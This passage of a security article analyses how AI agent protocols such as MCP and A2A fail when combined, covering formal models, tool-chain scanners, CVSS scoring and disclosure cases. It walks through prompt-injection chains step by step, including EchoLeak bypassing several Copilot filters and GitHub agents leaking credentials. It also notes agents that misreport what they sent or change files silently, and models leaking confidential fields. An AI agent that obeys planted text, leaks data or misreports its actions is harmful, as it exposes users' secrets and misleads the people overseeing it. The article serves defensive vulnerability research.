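Another short trace comes from the Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025 so that one agent can delegate a task to another, possibly at a different company. For any two agents A and B, Zheng and Zhang require that

delegation[A][B] ⊆ original_caps[A]

so an agent may pass on only permissions from its own original set. In the trace, one agent delegates a permission to a second, which passes it on to a third although the permission was never in the second agent's original set. A2A places no limit on this.

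A subcontractor that forwards a borrowed permission breaks the rule even if the third agent ends up with no more authority than the first had. Before treating such a trace as a breach, a triager would need to know whether the customer allows subcontracting.

### Joining two protocols with a bridge

To study a combination of two protocols, AgentThread imports the steps of both unchanged and adds bridge actions, which carry information from one to the other. In practice, the bridge is usually the host or a program that coordinates several agents. Each bridge has an explicit list of rights over context, credentials, tools, consent, delegation and audit records, and can take only the actions those rights allow.

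Passing a tool result into an agent's context, for instance, requires the right to write to that context. The web-page leak requires rights to both files and the network. A violating trace thus shows which right let the attack cross from one protocol to the other. An engineer could remove that right from the list and rerun the search to see whether the path disappears.

The most detailed trace runs from MCP to A2A. Suppose a company's coordinating agent reads supplier pages through an MCP server and delegates invoice checks to a bookkeeping agent, which may only read invoices. The company is invented, but the steps follow the trace:

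1. An MCP tool returns a page containing an attacker's text, and no component sanitises it.
2. The coordinator, which is the bridge, takes in the text. The model marks the bridge as tainted.
3. The tainted bridge delegates a task over A2A and includes permission to change payment details. The bookkeeping agent now has more authority than its original grant.
4. MCP's audit records cover the tool call and A2A's cover the delegation, but the coordinator's decision falls outside both. No complete record connects the page to the new permission.

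MCP lets untrusted text through, and A2A does not limit delegation. A reviewer could find either weakness by studying that protocol alone. But an adversary in the A2A model has to act within the delegation chain to widen the authority, while an adversary in the combined model only needs to control a tool's output.

### Replaying a trace on real software

A trace through a model is evidence only about the specification. To test a trace against the real software, Zheng and colleagues hand-wrote adapters, small programs that translate each step into a call to that software. The test ran the steps in order and checked after each one whether the invariant still held. If the software offered no way to perform a step, the researchers inspected its source code for the missing control and recorded the result as weaker evidence.

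These replays involve no language model, unlike the recordings that engineers make of agent runs. They therefore reproduce reliably, but they test only what the surrounding software allows.

Replay corrected the model at least once. In the MCP model, a session check did not fail safely, which would normally mean that the system allowed something it should have refused. When the researchers tested the actual software, its web transport layer compensated for this. A triager who relied on the model alone might have reported a flaw to the maintainers that did not affect their users.

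### Sorting the results

AgentThread labels each result by the text behind it and by whether the failure occurs in the model, the software or both. For a triager, the useful categories are these:

| Result | Meaning | Example | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken "must" | The software lacks a control that the specification requires | MCP tool output reaches the model unsanitised | Report a bug against the software |
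| Missed recommendation | The software omits something the specification only advises | An MCP client keeps no log of tool use | Ask for the control, and expect some maintainers to decline |
| Hardening gap | The researchers want a control that the specification never mentions | A2A sets no limit on passing permissions along | Propose a change to the specification |
| Modelling error | The model allows a step that the real protocol does not | The modeller left out an expiry check | Correct the model and withdraw the finding |
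| Ambiguous text | The specification supports more than one reading | The Agent Network Protocol is vague about closing a session | Ask the specification's editors which reading they intend |

When a specification is ambiguous, AgentThread puts every reading into the model, and TLC explores them all. A violation under one reading is a reason to clarify the specification but doesn't prove there is a vulnerability.

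The sorting matters because a vendor can reasonably reject a hardening gap that a researcher presents as a bug. Zheng and Zhang recommend presenting such gaps as feature requests or contributions to the specification, and reserving compliance reports for broken requirements. Each finding links back to its clause, so a triager can check the label quickly.

Even the clearest example of a broken "must" can be disputed. MCP's sanitising requirement applies to servers, but the violation is in the software kit for building them, so the kit's maintainers could answer that each server's developer should do the sanitising. Three official example servers, for web pages, databases and code repositories, provide stronger evidence because all 11 planted-text patterns that the researchers tried on them came through unsanitised. The July 2026 specification keeps the requirement.

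### What AgentThread found

The study covers MCP, A2A and three less familiar protocols. The Agent Network Protocol lets agents identify and contact one another across networks, the Agent Communication Protocol manages how agents run and exchange work, and the Agent Client Protocol connects code editors to coding agents. Zheng and colleagues applied 11 checks to each protocol, 55 in all. Of these, 35 produced a specification-level finding, 10 passed, and 10 did not apply or fell outside the study. Implementation tests confirmed 12 of the 35 findings.

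None of the five protocols passed every check, and all had gaps in audit records and credential handling. The problem the researchers rate as most severe is in the Agent Client Protocol, which lets an agent write files anywhere the editor can. The protocol does not restrict the location and makes asking for permission optional. Text planted in a code repository could therefore lead to lasting changes outside the project.

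The figure of 12 is uncertain because a separate summary of the same tests lists 20 findings that failed in both the specification and the software. Of the extra eight, six are for the Agent Client Protocol and two are for the Agent Network Protocol, and one of the eight concerns a check that the main results mark as not applicable. The model checker also found only 24 violations in the single-protocol models, so some of the 35 findings probably rest on missing or weak text rather than on a trace of their own.

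In total the researchers ran 80 tests: 64 on individual protocols, nine on combinations and seven on the example servers. The combinations break down as follows, where an obligation is a security rule that should survive joining the two protocols:

| Protocols joined | Obligations | Broken in the model | Tests beyond the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 9 | 7 | None |
| MCP and a second MCP server behind the first | 7 | 5 | Four tests that ran the software |
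| MCP and Agent Communication Protocol | 4 | 3 | None |
| A2A and Agent Communication Protocol | 5 | 3 | None |
| A2A and A2A across organisations | 4 | 2 | None |
| MCP and Agent Client Protocol | 6 | 4 | One test that ran the software, four checks of source code |
| Agent Network Protocol and MCP | 4 | 3 | None |
| Agent Network Protocol and A2A | 4 | 3 | None |
| **Total** | **43** | **30** | **Nine tests on two of the eight pairs** |

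So 21 of the 30 broken obligations, including all seven for MCP and A2A, have been shown only in models. Zheng and colleagues had no production bridge to replay those traces on.

The rate of 30 in 43 also depends on what the researchers decided to count. Twelve of the obligations are controls that check that the bridge does not, for example, invent a login or hide a delegation. The other 31 test whether an attack path exists. If all 12 controls passed, 30 of the 31 attack paths existed. In *AgentRFC*, which used five combined models and a different set of rules, 20 of 21 checks failed.

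### What the search leaves out

AgentThread combines protocols only in pairs, but a coding agent that uses an editor, several tools and a remote agent already involves three protocols. Adding a third to the model would multiply the number of states to search and make it harder to tell which bridge caused a failure. Zheng and colleagues also limited each search to 12 operations. The violations they found do not depend on that limit, since a short attack remains possible in a larger system. A pass is much weaker evidence than a violation, because the rule might fail at the thirteenth operation or with one more agent than the model included.

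AgentThread also doesn't model the language model. It lets the adversary use planted text to take control of the agent, as if the agent always obeyed. This assumption is sensible when designing a protocol, but a triager also needs to know whether a real agent would obey.

In *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration*, Mahapatra (2026) tested a related path with live models. Each agent had instructions not to send confidential material without authorisation. It received a made-up customer record through MCP, then chose whether to message a remote A2A agent or stop. The record began with a confidentiality notice, began with a line marking it as public, or had no label, while the customer's details stayed the same.

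With the public label, Claude Sonnet 5 sent at least one of those details word for word in 37 of 40 trials. GPT-5.6 Terra never did, and two other GPT-5.6 models did so in 5 and 10 trials. Without a label, Claude did so in 5 trials and the GPT models in none. The protocols allowed the message every time, so whether data left depended on the model and one line of text. The study had only ten scenarios and would have missed paraphrased details.

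Mahapatra also tested a case closer to the authority trace, in which a remote agent claimed that somebody had already approved an action and asked for it to be taken immediately. In 319 trials, about half with this message and half with a harmless one, no model requested a tool that would change anything. Mahapatra does not treat this as proof of resistance, because the task may have given the models little reason to use such a tool. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every path in a formal model will work in practice.

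AgentThread's choice of obligations is probably the easiest part to dispute, since the researchers wrote many of the rules that the protocols then broke. In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test, counting a failure only if it violates a security goal stated in the A2A specification and no clause of any strength prevents it. They also assume that every participant follows all recommendations and switches on every optional safeguard.

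They still found 11 vulnerabilities in A2A version 1.0.0, which is newer than the software Zheng and colleagues tested. In one, A2A does not carry the original requester's identity from one delegation to the next, so a malicious agent in the middle can collect credentials meant for others. This finding supports the concern about delegation without relying on AgentThread's rules.

The method's precision was 73.3%, which matches 11 correct findings out of 15. Lotfi and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find flaws directly from the specification. It proposed nine over two runs, and all nine failed verification because they broke rules Claude had overlooked. A current model might do better, but the comparison suggests that writing out the states and steps helps.

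### Searching the tools people install

A security team usually wants to know whether its own set of tools is dangerous. Toxic flow analysis addresses this question by starting from the installed tools, since a study of protocols cannot settle it. Invariant Labs (2025), Snyk's research division, argues that a security review has to consider every combination of an agent's tools because the agent may use any of them together. Twenty tools have more than a million possible combinations, too many to review by hand.

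The method draws a graph of the sequences in which an agent could use its tools. It labels each tool by how far to trust its content, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could send data out. It then looks for sequences in which an attacker's instructions could lead the agent to read sensitive data and send it out, and scores them. This would flag the web-page leak as soon as a user connected both servers, before any attack.

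It would also flag many useful agents, since reading messages, opening files and replying to people is ordinary office work. A warning means that a dangerous path exists, not that an agent has followed it, and the announcement gave no error rates. The labels can also be wrong. Snyk's *Agent Scan*, the current scanner, finds the agents on a computer and retrieves tool descriptions from their MCP servers. If a description omits network access, the scanner could miss a way for data to leave. AgentThread needs far more preparation, but it gives the triager the clause, the steps and sometimes a runnable test.

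Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, analyze source code, not just tool descriptions. Their system, SCAN-MCP, uses a language model to assess whether each tool's output or side effects could feed into each other tool on the same server. It then applies fixed rules to select chains of up to four tools that start with untrusted input and end in a dangerous operation. One such chain combines a tool that writes files with a tool that refuses commands on a forbidden list. The second tool checks the text of a command but not the contents of a file that the command runs, so forbidden commands can run from a file written by the first tool.

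SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports across 10,121 servers, and 8,422 of those reports involved chains. Manual testing of the reports from 100 servers confirmed 19 of 20 chains. That confirmation rate may not hold for the full set, because the 19 chains came from only nine servers and none of the 20 came from a server with 50 or more tools. Such servers account for 31% of all chain reports.

The filters behind that precision also discarded real flaws. The researchers confirmed 27 chains on the same servers with the filters off, so the full system had missed at least eight. The system also looks only within a single server, so it would not find the web-page leak, which needed two servers.

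*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) works backwards from dangerous operations, such as running code, to the tools that could supply their input, and then gets a live agent to follow the chain. It confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 20 open-source agent applications, and 302 of them (83%) needed more than one tool. In the hand-tested SCAN-MCP sample, chains made up only 19 of 124 confirmed flaws (15%). Much of the difference probably comes from where each team looked, so neither percentage shows how common composition failures are.

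Such searches can also look for failures that happen without an attack. *MCPHunt* (2026) gives live agents legitimate tasks across eight MCP servers, plants fake secrets in their files, and records whether a secret the agent read in one place turns up across a trust boundary. It separates cases where the user asked for an exact copy from those where the agent could have removed the secret, because only the second kind breaks policy.

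A check from Zha and colleagues would be the easiest of these to add to an ordinary report, and it requires no formal model. For each of the 19 confirmed chains, they reset the system and tried the final tool alone, with the same attacker privileges and several forms of input. The harm never occurred. A researcher who includes this comparison gives the triager direct evidence that the harm depends on the earlier steps.

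## Showing harm and rating the severity of a chain

Even when tests show that the harm depends on the earlier steps, a triager still has to rate the severity of the whole chain. CVSS is an awkward fit because it rates individual vulnerabilities, and a composition failure may not contain any.

### How CVSS builds a score

A CVSS 3.1 base score combines exploitability and impact. Exploitability depends on whether the attack works over a network and whether it requires special conditions, an account or action by a victim. Impact is the loss of confidentiality, integrity (protection from unauthorised changes) and availability, each rated none, low or high.

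The analyst also decides whether the "scope" changes, which happens when a flaw in a component under one security authority harms resources under another. A standard example is a program that escapes from a virtual machine and reads files on the host computer. A scope change raises the score. If there is no impact, the score is 0.0 however easy the attack is.

The *User Guide* (2019) from FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, gives advice on scoring chains, although chaining is not a formal part of the standard. The analyst combines the exploitability of the easiest way in with the worst impact. In the guide's example, one flaw lets a remote attacker run code with limited effects if a user cooperates, and another gives a local user full control of the machine. The flaws score 6.3 and 7.8 separately, but chaining them gives a remote attacker full control, which scores 8.8.

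FIRST tells analysts to list each vulnerability and its score beside the chained score. For a chain of permitted steps, that list would be empty. Literally applying the rule of using the worst impact among the steps would also give the wrong answer, because each harmless step has an impact of none.

### Scoring the web-page leak

Suppose the maintainer has fixed the conversion server's own bugs, and the server can read only a folder of private documents that the user has allowed. Each step scores 0.0 because fetching a page does no damage, reading an allowed file gives nobody new access, and sending a web request is the fetching server's job.

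The analyst therefore has to score the chain as one vulnerability in the agent system. The attacker works over a network without an account or special conditions, and obtains private files but does not alter or delete them. If the scope changes and no user has to act, the calculation is

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

Impact = 7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.56 − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 3.99

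Score = 1.08 × (3.89 + 3.99) ≈ 8.51

CVSS rounds up to the next tenth, so the chain scores 8.6. The four decimals in the first line are the weights for a network attack, low complexity, no account and no user action. The 0.56 is the weight for a high loss of confidentiality. If a user must act, the last weight in the first line drops to 0.62 and the score falls to 7.4.

The scope decision matters about as much:

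| | No user action | User must act |
|---|---|---|
| Scope changes | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| Scope does not change | 7.5 | 6.5 |

Analysts could reasonably disagree about both decisions. The user asked for a summary of the attacker's page, but that is ordinary use of the product. On scope, FIRST's example is a simple PDF reader that lets a malicious document compromise other files on the same computer. The scope does not change, because the reader has no authorisation system separate from the operating system's. An agent host that just runs with its user's permissions resembles that reader. A host that decides which server may read which files is more plausibly a separate authority.

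FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* replaces the scope decision with separate ratings for the vulnerable system and for other affected systems. The analyst still has to decide where the vulnerable system ends, which is difficult when the fault lies in how components are combined.

### What the score leaves out

The base score doesn't include a success rate. An analyst might rate the attack's complexity as high because it depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, which would lower the score from 8.6 to 6.8. But complexity has only two settings, so a chain that works 45% of the time and one that works 1% of the time could get the same score.

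The score also doesn't show how many customers have the dangerous set of tools. If an attack needs a particular configuration, FIRST tells analysts to assume that configuration, provided it is reasonable. A leak that needs two MCP servers therefore scores the same whether most customers have connected both or almost none have. The score doesn't depend on the permissions a customer granted either, so it is the same for an agent that can read a single folder and one that can read the whole company's files.

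FIRST counts a configuration as unreasonable if it deliberately makes the system vulnerable, for example by disabling security features, or if the vendor has said never to use it. Settings that let an agent act without asking are hard to classify under this rule because the vendor offers them as a normal convenience, but they switch off a safeguard.

Customers can use CVSS's environmental metrics to adjust a score for their own systems. They must do this themselves because NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, supplies only base scores. FIRST warns that a base score measures severity and should not be used alone to judge risk. This matters more for agents than for most software because the customer often chooses the tools that make the chain possible.

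OWASP, a software security non-profit, is developing AIVSS, a scoring system for AI agents. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. It appears to be the latest version, although version 1.0 was due in 2026 (*OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats*, 2025).

AIVSS starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and adjusts it for ten features of agents that can make a flaw worse, then for the level of threat and the defences in place. The features include autonomy, tool use and unpredictable behaviour, so AIVSS covers some of what CVSS omits. OWASP includes a caveat about ordinal scales, on which a higher number means a worse risk but the gaps between numbers have no fixed size. The analyst must still decide whether the starting score describes one tool call or the whole chain.

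### EchoLeak, a chain with one owner

Microsoft accepted one chain as a single vulnerability, CVE-2025-32711 (EchoLeak), and fixed it. The vulnerability affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email and files. Researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could send an employee an email containing disguised instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could read the email and leak internal information to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

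*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past Microsoft's defences. A classifier meant to catch planted instructions let the email through. Copilot then put the outsider's text into the same context as internal files. A filter for outside links missed one in Copilot's answer. A browser rule limiting which sites the answer could contact allowed the request because it went through a trusted Microsoft service.

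Two of those filters failed to block what they were designed to block, so this was only partly a composition failure. Still, the severity came from the combination. An attacker who got past only the first two filters would have needed the employee to click a link. By the CVSS formula, that requirement would lower Microsoft's score from 9.3 to 8.2.

Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 (critical) and NVD scored it 7.5 (high), according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Microsoft recorded a scope change and a small loss of integrity, and NVD recorded neither. Adding only the scope change to NVD's rating would raise it to 8.6, which accounts for 1.1 of the 1.8 points between the two scores. Both marked the attack as needing no user action, although the employee had to use Copilot at some point. That is a precedent for not counting ordinary use of an agent as user action, though a user who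 selects an attacker's page arguably does more than one who receives an email.

Aim gave Microsoft a working proof of concept in January 2025. Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss told Goldman (2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*) that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and discovered further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the completed fix to May, about four months after the report. Goldman gives five months, which is closer to the time between the report and publication on 11 June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers, so the demonstrated harm was limited to what Aim's test could extract.

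Ownership was clear because Microsoft ran Copilot, its filters and the service that forwarded the data. It could fix everything on its own servers without customers having to install anything. Even so, Gruss considered the delay very long for a flaw of this kind. He attributed it partly to the time needed to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. This would presumably take longer with several companies involved.

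Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, writes that Aim disclosed several chains to Microsoft. The public CVE entry for EchoLeak describes a complicated attack in one sentence and lists only one type of weakness, injection. A security team that read only the entry would not learn that a link filter and a browser rule had also failed.

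### Three agents on GitHub

Aonan Guan, a security engineer, got much less consistent responses when he reported a similar weakness to three companies. Johns Hopkins University researchers Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong helped him, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. They tested agents used with GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on code repositories.

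Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks proposed code changes, Google's Gemini CLI Action responds to issues (bug reports and requests), and GitHub's Copilot Agent writes code for issues that a developer assigns to it. All three read text that outsiders could write, ran where credentials were available, and could post their output to the repository. In each case, planted text led the agent to reveal credentials.

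Guan reported the Claude flaw in October 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal more sensitive data, such as GitHub tokens, and Guan confirmed that it could. In November Anthropic raised the severity from 9.3 to 9.4, paid $100 and added to the security advice in its documentation.

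GitHub first dismissed the Copilot report as a "known issue" that it "could not reproduce", then paid $500 in March 2026. In an account that ThreatCluster reproduces, Guan says he got past three defences that Copilot had and the other two agents lacked: environment filtering, secret scanning and network restrictions. He also says Google paid $1,337, an amount The Next Web had listed as undisclosed.

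None of the companies had assigned a CVE or published an advisory when Guan disclosed the attacks in April 2026. Oddly, Copilot's customers received a CVE for EchoLeak although they had nothing to install, while projects that had pinned their workflows to an old version of one of these agents received no such notice. Automated scanners would not have warned them either, because they rely on CVEs.

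The 9.4 rating is a base score, so it also does not show how exposure differed between customers. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes that GitHub Actions, at least with the standard trigger, does not by default give secrets to changes proposed from outsiders' copies of a repository. A project's exposure therefore depended partly on how it had set up its workflow.

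A flaw with a lower severity rating can also earn a larger reward. In January 2026 RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, reported a flaw in another Anthropic tool, the Claude Code GitHub Action, that could have given an attacker write access to repositories. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* reports that Anthropic fixed the core problem within four days and paid $4,800. Anthropic rated the flaw 7.8 under CVSS 4.0, lower than Guan's, but paid 48 times as much for it.

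One possible reason is that RyotaK found a specific bypass that Anthropic could close, while Guan demonstrated a general weakness that filters and instructions can reduce but not eliminate. The rules of the bounty programme may also have mattered, and the two ratings may come from different versions of CVSS. Similar reports have continued, and in June Microsoft (2026) described how the Claude Code GitHub Action could expose a workflow's secrets when it processed untrusted GitHub content.

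### How far the damage travels

To rate impact, a triager needs to know where a flaw's effects end. Ji, Wei and colleagues studied this in October 2026 in *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems*, using known flaws in open-source components. These are ordinary vulnerabilities rather than composition failures, but their effects can pass through the same tools and hosts.

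The OSCAR system first reads the public advisory and the patch to find out what triggers the flaw and what the fix should prevent. It then runs the same agent task with the vulnerable version and the fixed version, keeping everything else the same. In one example, the researchers planted a marker in a file outside the folder that a tool was allowed to read. The vulnerable version opened the file, and the fixed version refused. OSCAR traced the marker from the tool's reply, through the host, to the text the model received.

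In a preliminary study of 52 cases, the researchers set up conditions that would trigger each flaw, and 51 had a real effect. The effect reached the model in 32 of those cases, got only as far as the tool's reply in 15, and never appeared in the reply in four. The host often stopped the effect, either deliberately or by accident. It removed sensitive text in nine cases and lost the relevant content in six while converting an image or other attachment.

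OSCAR then classified 50 new cases, 28 with a real effect and 22 without, and got 48 right. A simpler test, which checked only whether the vulnerable code could run, found all 28 real effects but also flagged 16 of the 22 harmless cases. Without the fixed version for comparison, OSCAR's false alarms rose from one to five. OSCAR also identified how far the effect had travelled in 24 of the 28 real cases.

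Finally, Ji and colleagues scanned five agent hosts that work with ARIS, an open-source system for automated research. The hosts' dependencies had 303 known CVEs. They found 25 instances in which an agent could reach a vulnerable function through normal features, and nine of these had a confirmed effect. These nine involved only five different CVEs, because some hosts shared components.

In five of the nine cases, the effect reached the model. For example, a flaw in a widely used web library sent a stored credential to the wrong server, and the credential then appeared in the text given to the model. In the other four, the component wrote or changed a file in the wrong place and the tool's reply didn't mention it, so a triager who read only the conversation would have missed the failure.

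OSCAR confirmed damage in nine of 25 instances, so a count of known CVEs would greatly overstate the confirmed damage. The other 16 instances are not necessarily safe, because OSCAR either found no effect under the conditions tested or could not gather enough evidence. The researchers also created the triggering conditions themselves, so the results do not show how often such damage happens in ordinary use.

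### Demonstrating harm without victims

OpenAI requires "plausible and material harm" but does not specify how much a researcher has to show. FIRST tells analysts to score only the damage they are confident the attacker can cause. For example, if a web server reveals an administrator's password, the analyst should count the disclosure of the password but not control of the machine, unless the attacker is known to have somewhere to use the password.

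The same rule applies to a token that an agent leaks. The leak alone proves only a loss of confidentiality. To show that the attacker could also change code, the researcher needs to use the token, which is safe with a test token that works only on the researcher's own repository. When Anthropic asked Guan about GitHub tokens, it was asking for this kind of evidence of how far the attack could go.

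The tests below use only accounts and data that the researcher owns:

| Possible harm | Safe demonstration |
|---|---|
| A private file leaks | A unique fake secret arrives at a server the researcher controls |
| A stolen token gives an attacker control | A limited test token makes a harmless change in a test repository |
| An attacker takes over an account | The researcher takes over a second account of their own, from a device that has never used it |
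| An agent changes stored data | The file or database differs from a copy made before the run |
| One customer's data reaches another | A marker planted in one test organisation appears in a second one |

In each case the evidence should come from the place where the harm happens, because an agent may report that it sent a file when the request failed, or may change a file without mentioning it. A unique marker also rules out a convincing password that the model invented.

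Researchers should stop once the marker has arrived, because reading a real customer's file would add little to the proof and would harm that customer. Researchers usually cannot find out how many customers have the same tools, permissions and settings, but the vendor often can if the report lists the exact combination that the chain needs. The triager can then record the number of affected customers and the chain's success rate beside the CVSS score. A chain rated 8.6 that works 45% of the time and affects half of all customers needs a faster response than one with the same score that depends on a set-up only three customers use.

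## When the vendor says the behaviour is intended

A vendor can agree that a chain works and does serious damage, and still close the report because the product behaved as intended. Sometimes the vendor is right, as when a report complains that a delete button deletes files. But "intended" can mean at least four different claims, and evidence that refutes one may be irrelevant to the others.

### Four claims and how to test them

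| Vendor's reply | What it claims | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The feature works as specified | The product does what its documentation promises | A published requirement that the behaviour breaks, or documentation that describes something safer |
| The attack is outside our threat model | The attacker needs access that the product never claimed to defend against | A successful run in a supported set-up by an attacker who starts without that access |
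| The customer configured it | The customer's own choice created the exposure | The same failure on a fresh installation with default settings |
| We know about the risk, but it has no complete fix | Some risk will remain whatever the vendor does | A specific control that stops the chain and leaves legitimate uses working |

A threat model defines which attackers, inputs and harms a product should withstand. A vendor that relies on one to dismiss a report should have written it down before the report arrived, because otherwise it could write one afterwards that excludes any awkward attack.

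In a composition failure, a vendor can easily claim that its component meets its specification, but that claim is often irrelevant. In the web-page leak, the researcher's complaint is about the whole sequence, so replying that either server meets its specification would not answer it.

A vendor that says no complete fix exists is conceding the risk. The remaining questions are whether a partial fix is worth making and whether customers know what risk they are accepting. Vendors also combine different claims, as GitHub did when it first told Guan that his finding was a known issue and that it could not reproduce the finding.

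### How MCP starts a local server

An MCP host can connect to a server on another machine or start one on the user's own computer. For local servers, the protocol offers a connection method called stdio (standard input and output), in which the host launches the server as a program and exchanges text with it directly. The host needs a configuration entry with the command to run, its arguments and some environment settings.

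Cantina, a security company, traced such an entry through the official Python and TypeScript software kits for adding MCP to applications. Both kits pass the command in the entry to the operating system, which runs it before the kit has confirmed that the program is an MCP server. If the program is something else, the connection fails, but the command has already run.

This is harmless when the user wrote the entry. Cantina says it becomes dangerous when an application accepts launch settings, an outsider's text can reach those settings, and the launched program has privileges an attacker would want.

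OX Security, which sells security products, found applications that met all three. It contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026 and published its findings in April. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes four ways to reach the launch settings. Some web applications let visitors enter them without signing in. Others filtered the input, but OX got past the filters. In some code editors, a malicious page could lead the agent to change the configuration file. OX also submitted a test entry to 11 public directories of MCP servers, and nine accepted it. It reports running commands on six production platforms.

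### What Anthropic said

OX asked Anthropic to change the protocol, and Anthropic declined. The flyingpenguin blog post *Ox Security Report*, which takes OX's side and promotes its author's own alternative, quotes Anthropic's reply as OX reported it: "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". According to OX, Anthropic also considered developers responsible for checking inputs.

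VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that the only word Anthropic explicitly stated on the record was "expected", and that the longer explanation came from OX. Anthropic had issued no separate statement and did not answer VentureBeat's request for comment.

flyingpenguin also collects replies from four other organisations and treats all five as the same answer. They are not:

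| Organisation | Reply, as flyingpenguin reports it | Claim it makes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Launching a program is an explicit part of how stdio servers work | Works as specified |
| FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers | The specification calls for the launch | Works as specified |
| LangChain, a framework for building agents | The application's author must check untrusted input | Outside the threat model |
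| Cursor | The user must accept the change to the configuration file | The user chose it |
| Google, for its Gemini CLI coding agent | Known issue, with no CVE and no fix planned soon | Known risk |

Cursor's reply is the easiest to test, because it is wrong if a changed configuration takes effect without a click. OX's page is inconsistent about whether this happens. One passage lists Cursor and another editor, Windsurf, as open to "zero-click" attacks, while the questions-and-answers section names Windsurf as the only editor where the attack needed no user interaction. If the second passage is right, Cursor's reply holds for this attack.

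Cursor has also acted when approval failed. Cantina describes a separate advisory in which planted text could lead Cursor's agent to write a new server entry to a file and so run code on the victim's machine. The fix stopped the agent from writing such files without approval. Cursor's position is therefore a rule that researchers can check, and Cursor treats a breach of it as a vulnerability.

Google's reply leaves a researcher fewer ways to follow up. Google accepts that the problem exists, so another demonstration would add little. A better follow-up would show that an approval step like Cursor's stops the attack without making the tool unusable.

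### Checking OX's figures

OX puts the exposure at more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. These figures measure different things, and none is a count of systems an attacker could take over.

The download total appears to be a sum. flyingpenguin lists 73 million downloads for Anthropic's Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM, which connects applications to many models, and 22 million for FastMCP, which add up to 152 million. Installing a library often also downloads the kit it depends on, so one installation may count twice, and automated build systems download the same packages repeatedly. More importantly, a developer who uses the kit with a fixed command is not exposed to this attack.

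The server figures have a similar gap. OX found 7,374 servers through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. That is less than 4% of the 200,000, and the rest is an estimate.

OX also announces ten CVEs. Its table has ten rows but only nine different numbers, because CVE-2026-33224 appears twice, once for Bisheng, marked as patched, and once for Jaaz, marked only as reported. One of those entries is presumably a mistake. As of April, the table marked three products as patched (LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT), six as reported and one with a warning. Some of the other seven may have been patched since.

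The rows also differ widely in the access an attacker needs. An attacker needed no account to exploit Agent Zero's flaw, but had to be signed in to exploit LiteLLM's and able to intercept network traffic to exploit DocsGPT's. OX rates all three critical. The CVEs are still good evidence that several applications let outsiders reach the launch settings, but they do not settle whether the protocol is at fault, because each belongs to an application.

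### What the MCP rules cover

MCP's maintainers had recognised part of the danger before OX wrote to Anthropic. In July 2025, *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed that hosts offering one-click installation of local servers must show the user the full command with a warning, and must not run it until the user approves. The proposal, which is now final, describes silent execution as a critical vulnerability in the hosts' software, so the maintainers never considered it acceptable to run any command from any source.

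Delimarsky also notes that, even under the rule, users may approve a malicious command, attackers may disguise one, and developers may build the approval step badly.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* repeats the requirement and recommends running local servers in a sandbox, an isolated environment with little access to the rest of the computer. It also says that stdio is "not inherently vulnerable". These rules would have helped with an editor that silently installs a server. They are poorly suited to a web application where an anonymous visitor enters the command, because the person who sees the consent prompt could be the attacker.

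Model Context Protocol's security policy also warns that stdio "is not a sandbox". It explains that a malicious local server can already run code because someone launched it, and a malicious host already controls any server it starts. The software kits do not protect either from the other. The policy excludes reports in which the only harm is that one crashes, stalls or exhausts the other.

OX's attacker is a third party, separate from the host and the server, who chooses which program becomes the server. The crash exclusion covers a different attack, so citing it alone would not justify rejecting a report against the kits. A better argument for rejection is the policy's broader assumption that whoever supplies the command already has permission to run programs. A researcher can defeat that argument for a particular application by supplying the command from an account without that permission.

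After OX's first report, Anthropic updated the security policy to advise developers to use stdio adapters "with caution", according to flyingpenguin. Model Context Protocol lists many changes in the protocol's July 2026 revision, but none to how stdio launches commands. The current specification still describes a local server as a "client-launched subprocess" (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The next revision is due on 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026). Maintainers must finish and merge every proposal about two and a half months before a release, so the deadline for this one is mid-January. Even if they replaced the launch method, the old one would probably remain for some time, because the project now gives developers at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature.

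### Composition failure or unsafe default

Most of the flaws in OX's table look like the invoice bug. A web application that lets an anonymous visitor choose a command to run on its server lacks a check, which its maintainer can add. The MCP kit provides the ability to run commands, but a triager can see what went wrong without an end-to-end rule.

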